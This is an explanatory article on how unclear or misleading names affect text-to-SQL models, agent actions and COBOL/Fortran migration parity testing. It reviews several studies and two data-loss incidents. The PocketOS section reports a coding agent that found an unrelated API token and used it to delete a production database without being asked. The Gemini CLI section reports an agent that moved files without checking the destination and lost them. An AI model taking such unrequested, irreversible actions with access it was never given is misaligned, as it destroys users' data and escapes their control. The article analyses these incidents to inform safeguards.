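```
SELECT COUNT(molecule_id) FROM molecule WHERE label = '-';
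```

This query counts the molecules that are not carcinogenic. If 40 of 100 molecules were carcinogenic, it would return 60. It runs without an error, and nothing about the result looks wrong.

The researchers then renamed the table Chem_Molecules and the column carcinogenic_flag. The new query was correct:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Chem_Molecules WHERE carcinogenic_flag = '+';
```

The model's first query used the right column, although Zhang and colleagues say that the name `label` made it hard to infer which column the question needed. The query had the wrong value, probably because that name doesn't make clear what the plus and minus signs refer to. Another table in the same database uses `-` for a single chemical bond. With the name `carcinogenic_flag`, `+` is the obvious way to write "yes".

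Looking at the data wouldn't have settled the matter, because the `label` column contains only the two signs. Column descriptions might have, but the researchers had deliberately left them out.

Renaming helped much less on average than in this example. The researchers merged 11 databases from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and tested models on 767 questions. With a basic text-to-SQL system, renaming alone raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 49.8% to 50.5%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 52.8% to 52.9%, a difference of about one question. Three other systems gained between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The models also received a few earlier questions with their correct queries, which can reveal what a column means regardless of its name. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may already handle some unclear names.

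### Abbreviations, vague words and local meanings

A reader who knows that a table lists employees can often expand an abbreviated column name such as eSal to "employee salary", but a code such as A12 contains nothing to expand.

A column name like "label" is a whole word, but it is vague and could describe too many things. In a database of Formula One results, a column called "rank" holds the rank of each driver's fastest lap, but many people would probably take it for the driver's finishing position.

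Some words also have a local meaning that is clear to the people who work with the data but can mislead everyone else. *Columbo* (Cai, Sheen and Doan, 2025) mentions a table of environmental data with JD in its name. Scientists often use JD for Julian day, a way of numbering dates, but here it is the name of the person who uploaded the data.

Wretblad, Holmström and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic SQL Column Descriptions and Their Impact on Text-to-SQL Performance*, estimated how common unclear columns are in BIRD. Two annotators sorted 798 columns by how easily somebody could describe them from the database alone:

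| What a reader needs | Columns |
|---|---|
| The names in the schema | 377 |
| The names and the stored data | 185 |
| More than the database provides, though a guess is possible | 218 |
| Documentation or expert knowledge | 17 |

About 29% of the columns were unclear even to somebody who could see the data. The boundaries between the categories are rather soft, however. The paper gives two figures for annotator agreement, 0.61 and 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement.

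### Guessing what an abbreviation stands for

Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Google on several databases, using both a plain prompt and more elaborate text-to-SQL systems. They found that accuracy was significantly correlated with how closely table and column names resembled natural language. Zhang and colleagues put the benefit of more natural names in that study at 5–10%.

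An earlier Amazon study, which Cai and colleagues build on, found that abbreviated column names reduced text-to-SQL accuracy by 10.54%. The study used artificial abbreviations made by dropping, shuffling or replacing letters, such as "mmj" for "medical". People rarely abbreviate words that way, so the figure may overstate the problem.

The Amazon team also built NameGuess, which asks a model to expand abbreviated names. Cai and colleagues developed a more thorough system, Columbo, which groups related tables and has GPT-4o summarize them. The model then splits each column name into parts, expands each part and joins the results. If it has expanded the same part in different ways, it checks whether one expansion should apply everywhere.

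The table's name is often an important clue to what a column name means. Without it, a model may expand RUSS_CD to "Russian Code". If the model knows the column is in a table called RUSSELL_INDEX, it can work out that the name means "Russell Code", after a family of stock market indexes.

| Data | NameGuess, correct | Columbo, correct |
|---|---|---|
| City governments | 81.5% | 85.2% |
| Finance | 73.8% | 87.6% |
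| University | 63.2% | 92.2% |
| Microsoft's sample company | 72.6% | 93.3% |
| Environmental science | 65.3% | 90.7% |

Columbo was better on all five collections, and the scores allow for synonyms such as "picture" and "photo". But it still got roughly 7% to 15% of names wrong. A wrong expansion such as "Russian Code" looks as convincing as a right one, so it replaces an unclear name with a misleading one.

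A data service for environmental scientists uses Columbo to help link 36,000 columns to a standard list of scientific concepts. On a labelled sample, standard matching methods were less than 30% accurate, but expanding the column names first raised accuracy to 83%. Staff confirm, reject or change each suggested link.

### Keeping a new name only if it helps

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EGREFINE*, don't trust a model's judgement of which name is best. Their system, EGRefine, has four steps:

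1. A model picks out columns whose names might confuse a text-to-SQL system.
2. It proposes three new names for each, using the neighbouring columns and some sample values.
3. EGRefine takes questions whose correct queries use that column and has two text-to-SQL systems answer them under each name. It keeps a new name only if average accuracy rises by at least 5 percentage points.
4. It makes the accepted names available without changing the original tables.

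The main test used 2,853 questions about databases whose column names other researchers had abbreviated. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Text-to-SQL system | Original names | Abbreviated | Model's first choice | EGRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| DIN-SQL | 80.4 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 |
| MAC-SQL | 63.8 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.2 |

For two of the three systems, adopting the model's first choice of name was worse than keeping the abbreviations. EGRefine prevented this by running the queries, and it renamed only 81 of 1,985 columns.

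The results somewhat overstate EGRefine's benefit, because it chose the names using the same questions that measured its success. It also used C3 and DIN-SQL to choose them, and MAC-SQL, which was not used, gained only 0.6 points. However, the gain for an excluded system isn't always that small, since C3 gained 4.5 points when EGRefine used DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL instead.

On BIRD, where most names are reasonably clear, EGRefine renamed 28 of 798 columns and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues also tried 96 new questions with C3, and accuracy rose from 47.92% to 48.96%. They point out that this gain is five times the gain on the original questions, but it comes from one more correct answer, 47 instead of 46.

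On the 126 BIRD questions that involved a renamed column, DIN-SQL answered 8 more correctly, but C3 answered 2 fewer and MAC-SQL 4 fewer. The overall gains for C3 and MAC-SQL must therefore have come from the other questions, and may be noise.

Unclear names also aren't always the main obstacle. On a benchmark built from real company data warehouses, the systems answered at most 8% of the 88 questions correctly, and EGRefine's usual model renamed nothing. The typical correct query was over 3,000 characters long, so even perfect names probably wouldn't have helped much.

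### Two false names that passed the test

Wang and colleagues list three accepted names from a BIRD table about Czech districts. A3 became region_name, A12 became population_density and A16 became total_population. Wretblad and colleagues print some rows of the same table, including these:

| District | A3 | A4 | A12 | A16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague | Prague | 1,204,953 | 0.2 | 99,107 |
| Benesov | central Bohemia | 88,884 | 1.6 | 2,674 |
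| Kladno | central Bohemia | 149,893 | 4.6 | 5,892 |

The name region_name fits column A3. But A16 can't be the total population, because A4 is the number of inhabitants, according to Wretblad and colleagues. And if A12 were population density, the capital would be the least densely populated of the three districts. The values in A12 look more like an unemployment rate, and those in A16 look more like a count of crimes.

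Both names passed because EGRefine checks whether a name leads to more right answers, not whether it correctly describes the column. Accuracy rose from 25% to 50% on the questions for A12 and from 0% to 25% on those for A16. The rise for A16 could be as little as one right answer in four attempts.

The new names could do more harm than the old ones. Someone asking for the population of Kladno might now get 5,892 and have no reason to doubt it, while a careful reader who saw the name A16 would at least have checked the documentation. Comparing the names with the stored values, as programmers did with date fields in COBOL, would have exposed both mistakes.

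### Descriptions, views and business definitions

The simplest remedy is to keep the name and add a description. Wretblad and colleagues gave six models the BIRD questions with different sets of descriptions. GPT-4o answered 30.1% of them correctly without descriptions, 33.3% with descriptions that people had corrected, and 36.8% with descriptions written by another model, Qwen2. When the researchers replaced every column name with a meaningless code, correct descriptions raised accuracy by more than 20%.

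Qwen2's descriptions beat the hand-corrected ones, even though annotators judged 7.7% of Qwen2's descriptions incorrect and most of the rest too wordy. Perhaps the extra detail helped. A set of descriptions can have a higher average score even if some of them are plainly false. The share of incorrect descriptions ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4o to 22% for Mistral 7B, but GPT-4o had an advantage because it had helped to write the reference descriptions.

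In *Query-Log-Informed Schema Descriptions and their Impact on Text-to-SQL*, Egorova (2025) proposes improving column descriptions by using records of past queries, which show how people use each column. If analysts who count carcinogenic molecules always ask for label = '+', their queries show that '+' means carcinogenic. But if the analysts misunderstood the column, a description based on their queries can repeat the mistake.

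Another remedy is a view, a saved query that people can use as if it were a table. For the chemistry database, it could be:

```
CREATE VIEW Chem_Molecules AS
SELECT molecule_id, label AS carcinogenic_flag
FROM molecule;
```

The original table keeps its names, so existing programs still work. But the data now has two sets of names, and somebody has to update the view when the table changes. EGRefine creates its views automatically, but to choose the names it needs a set of questions with correct queries. Choosing names for BIRD required running text-to-SQL systems about 9,000 times, which took an hour or two on one graphics processor.

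Wang and colleagues compared the two remedies on the abbreviated databases, using C3. Descriptions raised accuracy by 1.7 points, new names by 2.6 and both together by 3.9. The comparison is biased towards new names, because EGRefine had tested them, while the descriptions were untested.

Neither remedy helps much if the problem is how an organisation uses a word. BIRD includes hints that explain the relevant terms or columns for each question. These raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, far more than EGRefine's new names did. A hint written for a single question is more help than a model would usually get, but the difference suggests that many errors came from missing knowledge that a better column name couldn't supply.

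Organisations can record what their data terms mean in a maintained set of business definitions, often called a semantic layer. For example, it might specify that "annual" means the last 426 days. Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, built something similar for an archive of brain scans. They worked with researchers who use the archive to define its terms and relationships in a formal vocabulary. The AI model receives this vocabulary with each question and writes queries in SPARQL, a language designed for data organised this way.

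| What the model received | Questions right, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Readable names with labels and comments | 21 |
| Readable names without labels or comments | 17 |
| Generic names | 4 at most |

These are the best results from many combinations of models and settings, all in one subject area. The team also used the test questions to improve the vocabulary, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the system would handle new questions. With an ordinary SQL database generated from the same vocabulary, the best model answered 12 questions correctly with comments and 9 without.

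The main drawback is upkeep. For instance, when researchers said "pseudonym" to mean a subject's ID, the team could add it as a synonym. Fitch and Kurtz found that such changes became less frequent but never stopped.

### When a model should say it doesn't know

A model that writes column descriptions should leave a column blank if the database doesn't show what it means. Wretblad and colleagues told all six models to do this and gave them a standard sentence to use, but five of the models never used it.

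GPT-4o flagged 54 columns as unclear. Only 29 of these were among the 235 that the annotators had found unclear, or about 12%. A reader could work out the meanings of the other 25, 17 of them from the schema alone. Another 17 columns needed outside documentation, and GPT-4o flagged 3 of them.

GPT-4o's guesses described many of the unclear columns well, but anyone who checked only the descriptions it flagged would have missed most of the risky ones. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at identifying columns they lack the information to describe.

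### Clear names that are wrong

SNAILS, Columbo and EGRefine deal with names that are hard to understand. There is much less evidence about columns whose names are clear but false. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which they think plausible new names misled a model, but neither is convincing. One question is about the district with the second-highest number of crimes in 1995. The model ranked districts by a column called crime_count_95, while the query the researchers mark as correct ranks them by the number of bank accounts dated 1995. The model's query seems closer to the question.

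In the tests on functions, misleading names usually did more harm than anonymous ones, and the same may well be true of columns. EGRefine's first step would probably miss a column with a misleading name, because it looks for names that seem confusing. Researchers could easily use the chemistry database to test whether misleading column names do more harm. They could rename `label` to `safe_flag`, leave `+` to mean carcinogenic, and count how often models' queries use the wrong sign under that name and under `A2`.

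## Two incidents in which agents acted on an assumed meaning

If a model misreads a column called `label` and returns a wrong number, somebody may notice before relying on it, but an agent that runs commands can do damage before anybody can check. In two well-known incidents, agents lost people's data after apparently assuming that a word or command meant something it didn't. One happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, and the other involved Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, in July 2025.

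We can't estimate how often agents cause such losses from two incidents. We know about these because the people affected wrote about them, and nobody counted the times when an agent deleted or moved the right thing. The incidents are more useful for working out how such a loss happens, though even that is difficult because much of the public story comes from the agents' own explanations.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

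The PocketOS deletion happened on Friday 24 April. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written on a Saturday, the company's founder, Jer Crane, dates it to "yesterday afternoon" and mentions that 23 April was the day before the incident.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where programmers try out changes before customers see them. Customers use the production environment. According to Crane, this is what happened:

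1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database's files) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It used the token to send Railway this request:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
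```

The volume held the production database. Railway deleted it immediately, without asking for confirmation, and Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

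Railway agrees with the main facts, including that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. In the company's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all the data. Crane had thought the newer backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the data.

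### What the agent said about staging

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It answered that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. If that explanation is accurate, the agent took "staging" to limit what its request could affect, when the word only described where it was working.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* recommends skepticism about the details, since some of them come from the chatbot. Programmers had argued about chatbots' accounts of events after the Gemini incident, in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. One commenter thought that a model asked for its reasons just imitates how a person might answer. Another replied that the model can at least reread the session record, often faster than the user can.

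Both points seem right, and they apply to different parts of the agent's answer. Crane could check the record to see whether he had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. He couldn't check what the agent had believed about staging in the same way, and the agent described that belief only after it knew the outcome.

The request doesn't help much either, because it contains an ID but doesn't mention staging. Neither Crane nor Railway says what the volume was called or where the agent got the ID. Perhaps staging and production shared a volume, and the agent wrongly assumed that only staging used it. Or perhaps the agent picked the wrong ID. The word "staging" could easily have misled it in the first case, but would have mattered much less in the second.

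The assumption was understandable. Abdelwahab describes Railway's environments as separating production from staging "so an action in one doesn't reach into another". But he acknowledges that the API can treat the two the same. If a request identifies a volume by its ID and uses a token that works everywhere, it isn't limited to the environment where the agent is working.

Another reason to be careful with the agent's confession is that the rule it quoted didn't literally cover what it had done. The agent said it had broken its rules, and quoted one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that keeps past versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, though anybody who understood the rule's purpose would have applied it to a database too.

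### A token for managing web domains

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane had assumed it could do little more than manage domains, and says he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete volumes.

So the token's purpose misled Crane, but probably not the agent. An agent that thought the token worked only for domains would have had no reason to try it on a volume.

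Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. These limits mostly restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to limit what it could do. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But if the domains belonged to the production site, the token needed access to production and could presumably have deleted the production volume. Railway does offer finer permissions for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

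### Two meanings of "delete"

Customers could also delete a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their services. The dashboard waited 48 hours before removing the data, while the API removed it immediately. "Delete" therefore meant different things in the two places, much as "yes" did on different Knight Capital servers. Someone who knew only the dashboard could reasonably have expected to have two days to undo a mistake.

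Railway already knew that this could hurt customers. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after using the same request to resolve a conflict between two volumes. The request had deleted the wrong volume, whose name, `postgres-volume-vnwG`, didn't show that it held production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, and quoted a warning in the API documentation that the request "will permanently delete the volume and all its data."

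Anyone could therefore have looked up what `volumeDelete` meant, and the name was accurate. There is no evidence that the Cursor agent expected a delay. In its explanation, the agent said only that it hadn't read the documentation.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the company made the change because an agent deleted a production database.

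The repair then caused another misunderstanding. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user complained that Railway's tools reported a successful deletion but the volume still existed, and concluded that the deletion had failed. Railway's support bot replied that the deletion had worked, and that volumes containing data now stay for 48 hours before Railway removes them, so "deleted" had come to mean "scheduled for deletion". This misunderstanding was much safer, since the leftover volume cost about two cents a month.

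### The files that Gemini CLI lost

Anuraag Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and, as Slashdot notes, describes himself as a curious experimenter, not a developer. On 21 July 2025, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, he asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent couldn't rename its own working folder, so it tried to create a new one and move the files into it. In outline, it ran:

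```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

`mkdir` creates a folder, the two dots mean one level up, and the asterisk stands for every file. Afterwards, Gupta couldn't find the new folder or his files. The agent told him that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had lost his data.

Gupta's analysis starts from an ambiguity in `move`. The command puts a file inside the destination if that is an existing folder, but renames the file if nothing with that name exists. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that Microsoft's old operating system DOS had a separate rename command from its first version, and that Microsoft added `move` years later and let it rename files too. The name `move` doesn't indicate that the command can also rename files, so it is a good example of legacy semantics.

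Gupta argued that the folder never existed, so each file took the folder's intended name and overwrote the file before it, until only the last one was left. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeats this explanation, which doesn't match the command's documented behaviour.

According to Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, the agent runs its commands on Windows through cmd.exe, the traditional command line. Suppose somebody wants to move the files a.txt, b.txt and c.txt into a folder called `dest`, but the folder doesn't exist:

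| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| `move a.txt dest` | a.txt is now a file called `dest` |
| `move b.txt dest` straight afterwards | Windows normally asks before overwriting `dest` |
| `move * dest` at the start | An error |
| The same with PowerShell's `Move-Item` | The first file becomes `dest`, and the others stay where they are with an error |
| Gupta's account of `move * dest` | Each file overwrites the last, and only c.txt survives |

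The error in the third row comes from konomi.app's *Move to a Different Directory*, a guide to the command line. A Hacker News commenter reported the same error, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another insisted that Windows creates the missing folder instead. Neither result would destroy any files. The row on PowerShell, a newer command line, follows Microsoft's description and doesn't involve overwriting either.

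Overwriting is more plausible if the agent moved some files one at a time. Microsoft's page on `move` says the command doesn't ask before overwriting when it runs from a batch script (a file of saved commands), but it doesn't say whether a command from an agent is treated the same way. Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation for his theory, but that page doesn't discuss missing folders. He wrote that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows tool, had used AI to help with the analysis, and wanted experts to correct it.

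His theory also implies that one file called "anuraag_xyz project" should have remained in the folder one level up, but a commenter who examined the output noticed no such file there. Another observed that the original folder contained only subfolders after the `move` command, so the files had evidently gone somewhere. Commenters suggested that the agent's restrictions on working outside its project folder had interfered, but nobody showed how. We know that the files disappeared from the original folder and that the agent kept going without checking that the destination folder existed. The published evidence doesn't establish that `mkdir` failed or that the files overwrote one another.

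### Wording or missing safeguards

If the PocketOS agent's explanation is accurate, a better understanding of "staging" would probably have prevented the loss. Removing its access to production or delaying the deletion would have saved the data whatever the agent believed. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so he would have had time to undo a delayed deletion. antjanlaban also lost data through the same request, and the post doesn't show that "staging" was misread in that case.

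The wording may explain why the agent chose the wrong volume, but the token and the immediate deletion turned that choice into a loss. The wording doesn't explain why the agent searched for a credential nobody had given it for the task. Even if the volume had belonged only to staging, the agent would have deleted it without being asked.

There is even less reason to blame the wording of `move`. Its double meaning could have mattered only if the folder was missing, and even then it shouldn't have destroyed all but one of the files. The lack of a check explains more, because listing the new folder before moving anything would have shown the agent whether it existed, whatever had gone wrong with `mkdir`. The agent could also have avoided the double meaning by ending the destination with a backslash, as in `dest\`. When a commenter tried this with a single file and a missing folder, Windows gave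 an error instead of renaming the file.

At PocketOS, the agent needed to find out which service used the volume before it sent the request, because checking afterwards would have been too late. Asking a person to confirm might also have prevented the deletion. Crane wants companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already has settings that make it ask first, but that some programmers prefer to let it act without asking, partly to save time.

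A confirmation prompt also has to give the person enough information to spot a mistake. A tired programmer has little reason to refuse "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?", but would see the problem with "Delete the volume used by the production database?" Gupta would probably have approved the `move` command if he had seen it, because it looks right and he barely knew the tool.

Permissions work even when nobody is watching the agent, which is why Crane argues that safety rules belong in the API and its tokens and not just in the agent's instructions. But somebody has to decide in advance which permissions the agent will need. Gemini CLI couldn't have done what Gupta asked without permission to move files, and it later said that its restrictions prevented it from looking for the missing files outside the project folder.

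Delayed deletion lets people recover data if they notice the mistake within 48 hours, even if no one predicted it. It would have helped antjanlaban as much as Crane. However, it doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites or changes. Backups and versions saved in Git can protect ordinary files from this, as long as the agent can't delete those as well.

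## Moving old programs to new languages by checking behaviour

An agent that translates an old program into a new language has an advantage over the agents that lost data for PocketOS and Gupta, because the old program still runs and anyone can check whether the new one does the same thing. Companies now use agents to translate code full of old names. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, from October 2026, notes that COBOL still supports more than 40% of online banking systems. It also says that old software may have incomplete documentation, its original developers may have left, and some business rules may survive only in the code.

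### Running both programs on the same inputs

Suppose a shop has this rule in an old COBOL program, with DISCOUNT-PCT set to 90:

```
MOVE ORDER-TOTAL TO AMOUNT-DUE
IF MEMBER = "Y" AND ORDER-TOTAL < 500
    COMPUTE AMOUNT-DUE = ORDER-TOTAL * DISCOUNT-PCT / 100
END-IF
```

The name suggests 90% off, but the calculation charges members 90% of the price, so the discount is 10%. A faithful translation into Python looks like this:

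```
discount_pct = 90

def amount_due(order_total, member):
    if member and order_total < 500:
        return order_total * discount_pct / 100
    return order_total
```

An agent that trusted the name might "correct" the calculation to take 90% off. A parity test can catch this in five steps:

1. Choose the inputs, including what the files and databases contain at the start.
2. Run the old program and record its outputs.
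3. Restore the same starting state and run the new program on the same inputs.
4. Remove differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, and compare the outputs.
5. Investigate any remaining difference, repair the new program and repeat all the tests, because a repair can break something that worked before.

Four orders give these amounts:

| Order | Member? | Old program | Faithful translation | Translation that trusts the name |
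|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Yes | 180.00 | 180.00 | 20.00 |
| 200 | No | 200.00 | 200.00 | 200.00 |
| 499 | Yes | 449.10 | 449.10 | 49.90 |
| 600 | Yes | 600.00 | 600.00 | 600.00 |

The first and third orders expose the mistake. The test compares only amounts, so it would give the same result whatever the variable was called. This is why a parity test could catch the error with TODAYS-365 in Michael's report.

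A check that reads the code doesn't have this protection. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes how IBM evaluates its own translation tool with automatic checkers and a language model that judges the result. A judging model that reads `discount_pct` could be misled by the name in the same way as the model that wrote the translation, and might even prefer the version that charges 20.

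### How well models and agents do

OpenAI developed two tests of its models' work in less common languages. In one, a model must build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, and the engine must work like the widely used SQLite. In the other, the model must move an existing COBOL program to another language without changing the program's behaviour. By OpenAI's own assessment, its latest models have become better at building and migrating such software.

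An outside benchmark, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), tests models on rewriting working programs in another language. At the end of October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 69.83%, Gemini 4 Argon 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra 67.74%. The tasks differ from OpenAI's, and Vals AI has since revised its tests, so the order of the three models means little. But even the best models were some way from translating every program correctly.

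Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, published in September 2026, describes the company's own work for a European energy operator. Mistral's agents moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, an old language for scientific calculation, to the newer language C++. The program simulates an underground reservoir. It had no tests, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

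Fortran 77 limits names to six characters, so many are cryptic. A name's spelling can also affect how the program runs, which is unusual. Unless the programmer declares otherwise, a variable whose name starts with a letter from I to N can hold only whole numbers, so renaming RATIO to NRATIO could turn 0.75 into 0. A misspelled name creates a new variable without warning.

Mistral built the parity test before translating anything. Its agents added instructions to the Fortran program to save the values of variables at chosen points, and the C++ tests loaded these values and compared them with the new code's. In one run, the variable RHOG, the gas density, was 42.71834, so the new code had to produce the same number. The client's engineers chose which intermediate values mattered, and the final results had to match too.

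Intermediate values help locate an error, since a wrong final result could come from anywhere in 40,000 lines. They also make it harder for two errors to cancel out unnoticed. But somebody has to work out which value in the new program corresponds to RHOG. In Mistral's example, the old code calculates the density for every cell of the reservoir in one loop, while the new function calculates it for one cell at a time, so the two versions don't correspond line by line.

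The new program could produce matching numbers without being better code. In the first attempt, one agent translated each Fortran subroutine (a named block of code) without supervision. After a week the new program worked, but Mistral thought it looked like "Fortran retyped in C++ syntax", and it still kept its data in memory shared by the whole program. In the second attempt, agents worked in teams with separate planners, coders, testers and reviewers. They wrote better code but eventually got stuck on bugs. Mistral finally had a person direct the agents one module at a time.

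### Reaching the code that ordinary inputs miss

Mistral could ask the client's engineers which values to check, but many old business programs come with few test cases and nobody who knows what others to add. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe the Locksmith Loop, a way to generate tests automatically. They work at American Express and tested their own method.

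A conventional program called the migrator, not the language model, converts COBOL to Java by fixed rules. An AI agent steps in when testing gets stuck or the two versions behave differently. The name DISCOUNT-PCT can't mislead this kind of migrator, because it copies the multiplication without interpreting the name. The name could mislead the agent when it proposes a repair, but the repaired version has to pass the same tests.

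The tests are meant to cover as many branches as possible. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision. The shop's rule has two branches, one for orders that get the discount and one for the rest. Branch coverage is the share of branches that at least one test runs.

The system first sets up stand-ins for the files, databases and other programs that the COBOL program depends on, so that it can control what they return. It then searches for useful inputs by six methods. One method tests every pair of values from any two fields, which is enough to reach a branch that depends on, say, a particular record type and a particular status code. Ten fields with four possible values each have over a million (4¹⁰) combinations, but a few dozen tests can include every such pair.

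Another method learns from earlier tests. It gives each possible value a score and picks the highest:

score = x̄ + c√(ln t / n)

Here x̄ is the average number of new branches that the value has opened, n is the number of times the method has tried it, t is the number of choices so far, and c is a constant. The first term raises the score of values that have worked well, and the second raises the score of values the method has rarely tried.

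All six methods stopped within two or three branches of each other in coverage. Ferenczi and colleagues took this to mean that something in the program's structure was blocking the remaining branches. The agent therefore proposes a change to both programs to make one blocked paragraph (a named block of COBOL code) reachable, such as forcing a stand-in database to return a particular value or adding a direct call to the paragraph. The system keeps the change only if it reaches new branches and the two programs still behave the same. It then searches for inputs again from there.

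For each test, the system compares which paragraphs the COBOL and Java programs entered, which external operations they requested and in what order, and the final values of their variables. The first comparison needs names to match each COBOL paragraph with its Java counterpart, but the names are only labels, so it doesn't matter whether they describe the code.

| Program | Lines of COBOL | Paragraphs reached | Branches covered |
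|---|---|---|---|
| CBACT01C (open source) | 430 | 16 of 16 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| CBSTM03A (open source) | 924 | 24 of 25 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| Internal production-like program | 4,114 | 135 of 142 | 397 of 432 (91.90%) |

On the largest program, the input search reached 110 paragraphs, and the agent's changes made another 25 reachable. In CBSTM03A, paragraph coverage was nearly complete, but the tests missed more than a quarter of the branches. The paper's summary therefore overstates the result when it describes coverage of both open-source programs as nearly complete.

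The Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test, including all 166 for the production-like program, but the system accepted only tests on which the two programs agreed. When they disagreed, the agent proposed repairs and the system tried again, so the perfect score doesn't measure how accurate the first translation was. Some tests forced the program into particular paragraphs, perhaps in circumstances that would never arise in real use. Agreement in these tests is good evidence that the migrator translated the paragraph correctly, but weaker evidence that the new program would enter it at the right time.

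### Faults that the tests missed

Tests can run every branch and still miss a mistake. The four orders in the shop example cover both branches of the discount rule. If the translation has `order_total <= 500` instead of `order_total < 500`, all four orders still match. Only a member's order of exactly 500 exposes the fault, because the old program charges 500 and the new one charges 450.

*Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such misses are. The researchers generated 849 tests for a much larger program of 33,429 lines, covering 78.1% of its branches. They found 61 defects in the Java, and after repairs the two programs agreed on all 849 tests. They then planted 450 faults in the Java, one at a time, and reran the tests.

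The tests caught 214 of them, or 47.6%. These are the results for some of the faults in code that the tests reached:

| Planted fault | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Deleted an instruction to write data | 43 of 43 |
| Reversed a condition | 39 of 42 |
| Changed a comparison | 22 of 43 |
| Swapped AND and OR | 13 of 45 |
| Changed rounding or precision | 0 of 35 |

The tests were good at catching faults that changed the results for most inputs, but bad at catching those that changed only a few. Ferenczi and colleagues examined 32 of the faults that the tests missed. Six did not change the program's behaviour. Detecting each of the other 26 required an input that was not used by any test that reached the faulty code.

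By this standard, a translation that charges members 20 instead of 180 should be easy to catch, since almost any member's order reveals it. A slightly wrong name is more dangerous. If an agent trusts a variable called OVER-500 and writes `> 500` where the old program has `>= 500`, the programs differ only at 500.

The 47.6% may not match the share of real mistakes a parity test would catch, because agents may make different mistakes from the ones the researchers planted. The tests covered only runs that finished successfully, so they didn't check how the new program handles errors. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because American Express keeps the program and the tests confidential.

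### When somebody asks for a change

Even if the shop's translation passes every test, including an order of exactly 500, it still contains a variable called `discount_pct` that holds the percentage customers pay. Nobody had to change the name to pass the parity test, and the programmers who take over the new code may never have seen the COBOL.

Renaming the variable during translation can help, but a parity test can't check the new name either. Mistral's example replaces RHOG with a function called `gasDensity`. If an agent had called it `oilDensity`, the function would still have returned 42.71834 and passed.

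Now a manager writes, "Please raise the member discount to 15%." The obvious edit is to set `discount_pct` to 15. These are the results for a member's order of 200:

| Value of `discount_pct` | Customer pays | Actual discount |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (before the request) | 180 | 10% |
| 15 (trusting the name) | 30 | 85% |
| 85 (following the calculation) | 170 | 15% |

The parity test is no longer much help. The old program charges 180, and the test correctly reports a difference for both edits, because the manager asked for a different charge. The test can still confirm that non-members pay the same as before, but both edits pass that check. To tell the edits apart, somebody has to work out from the request that the customer should pay 170 and test for that amount.

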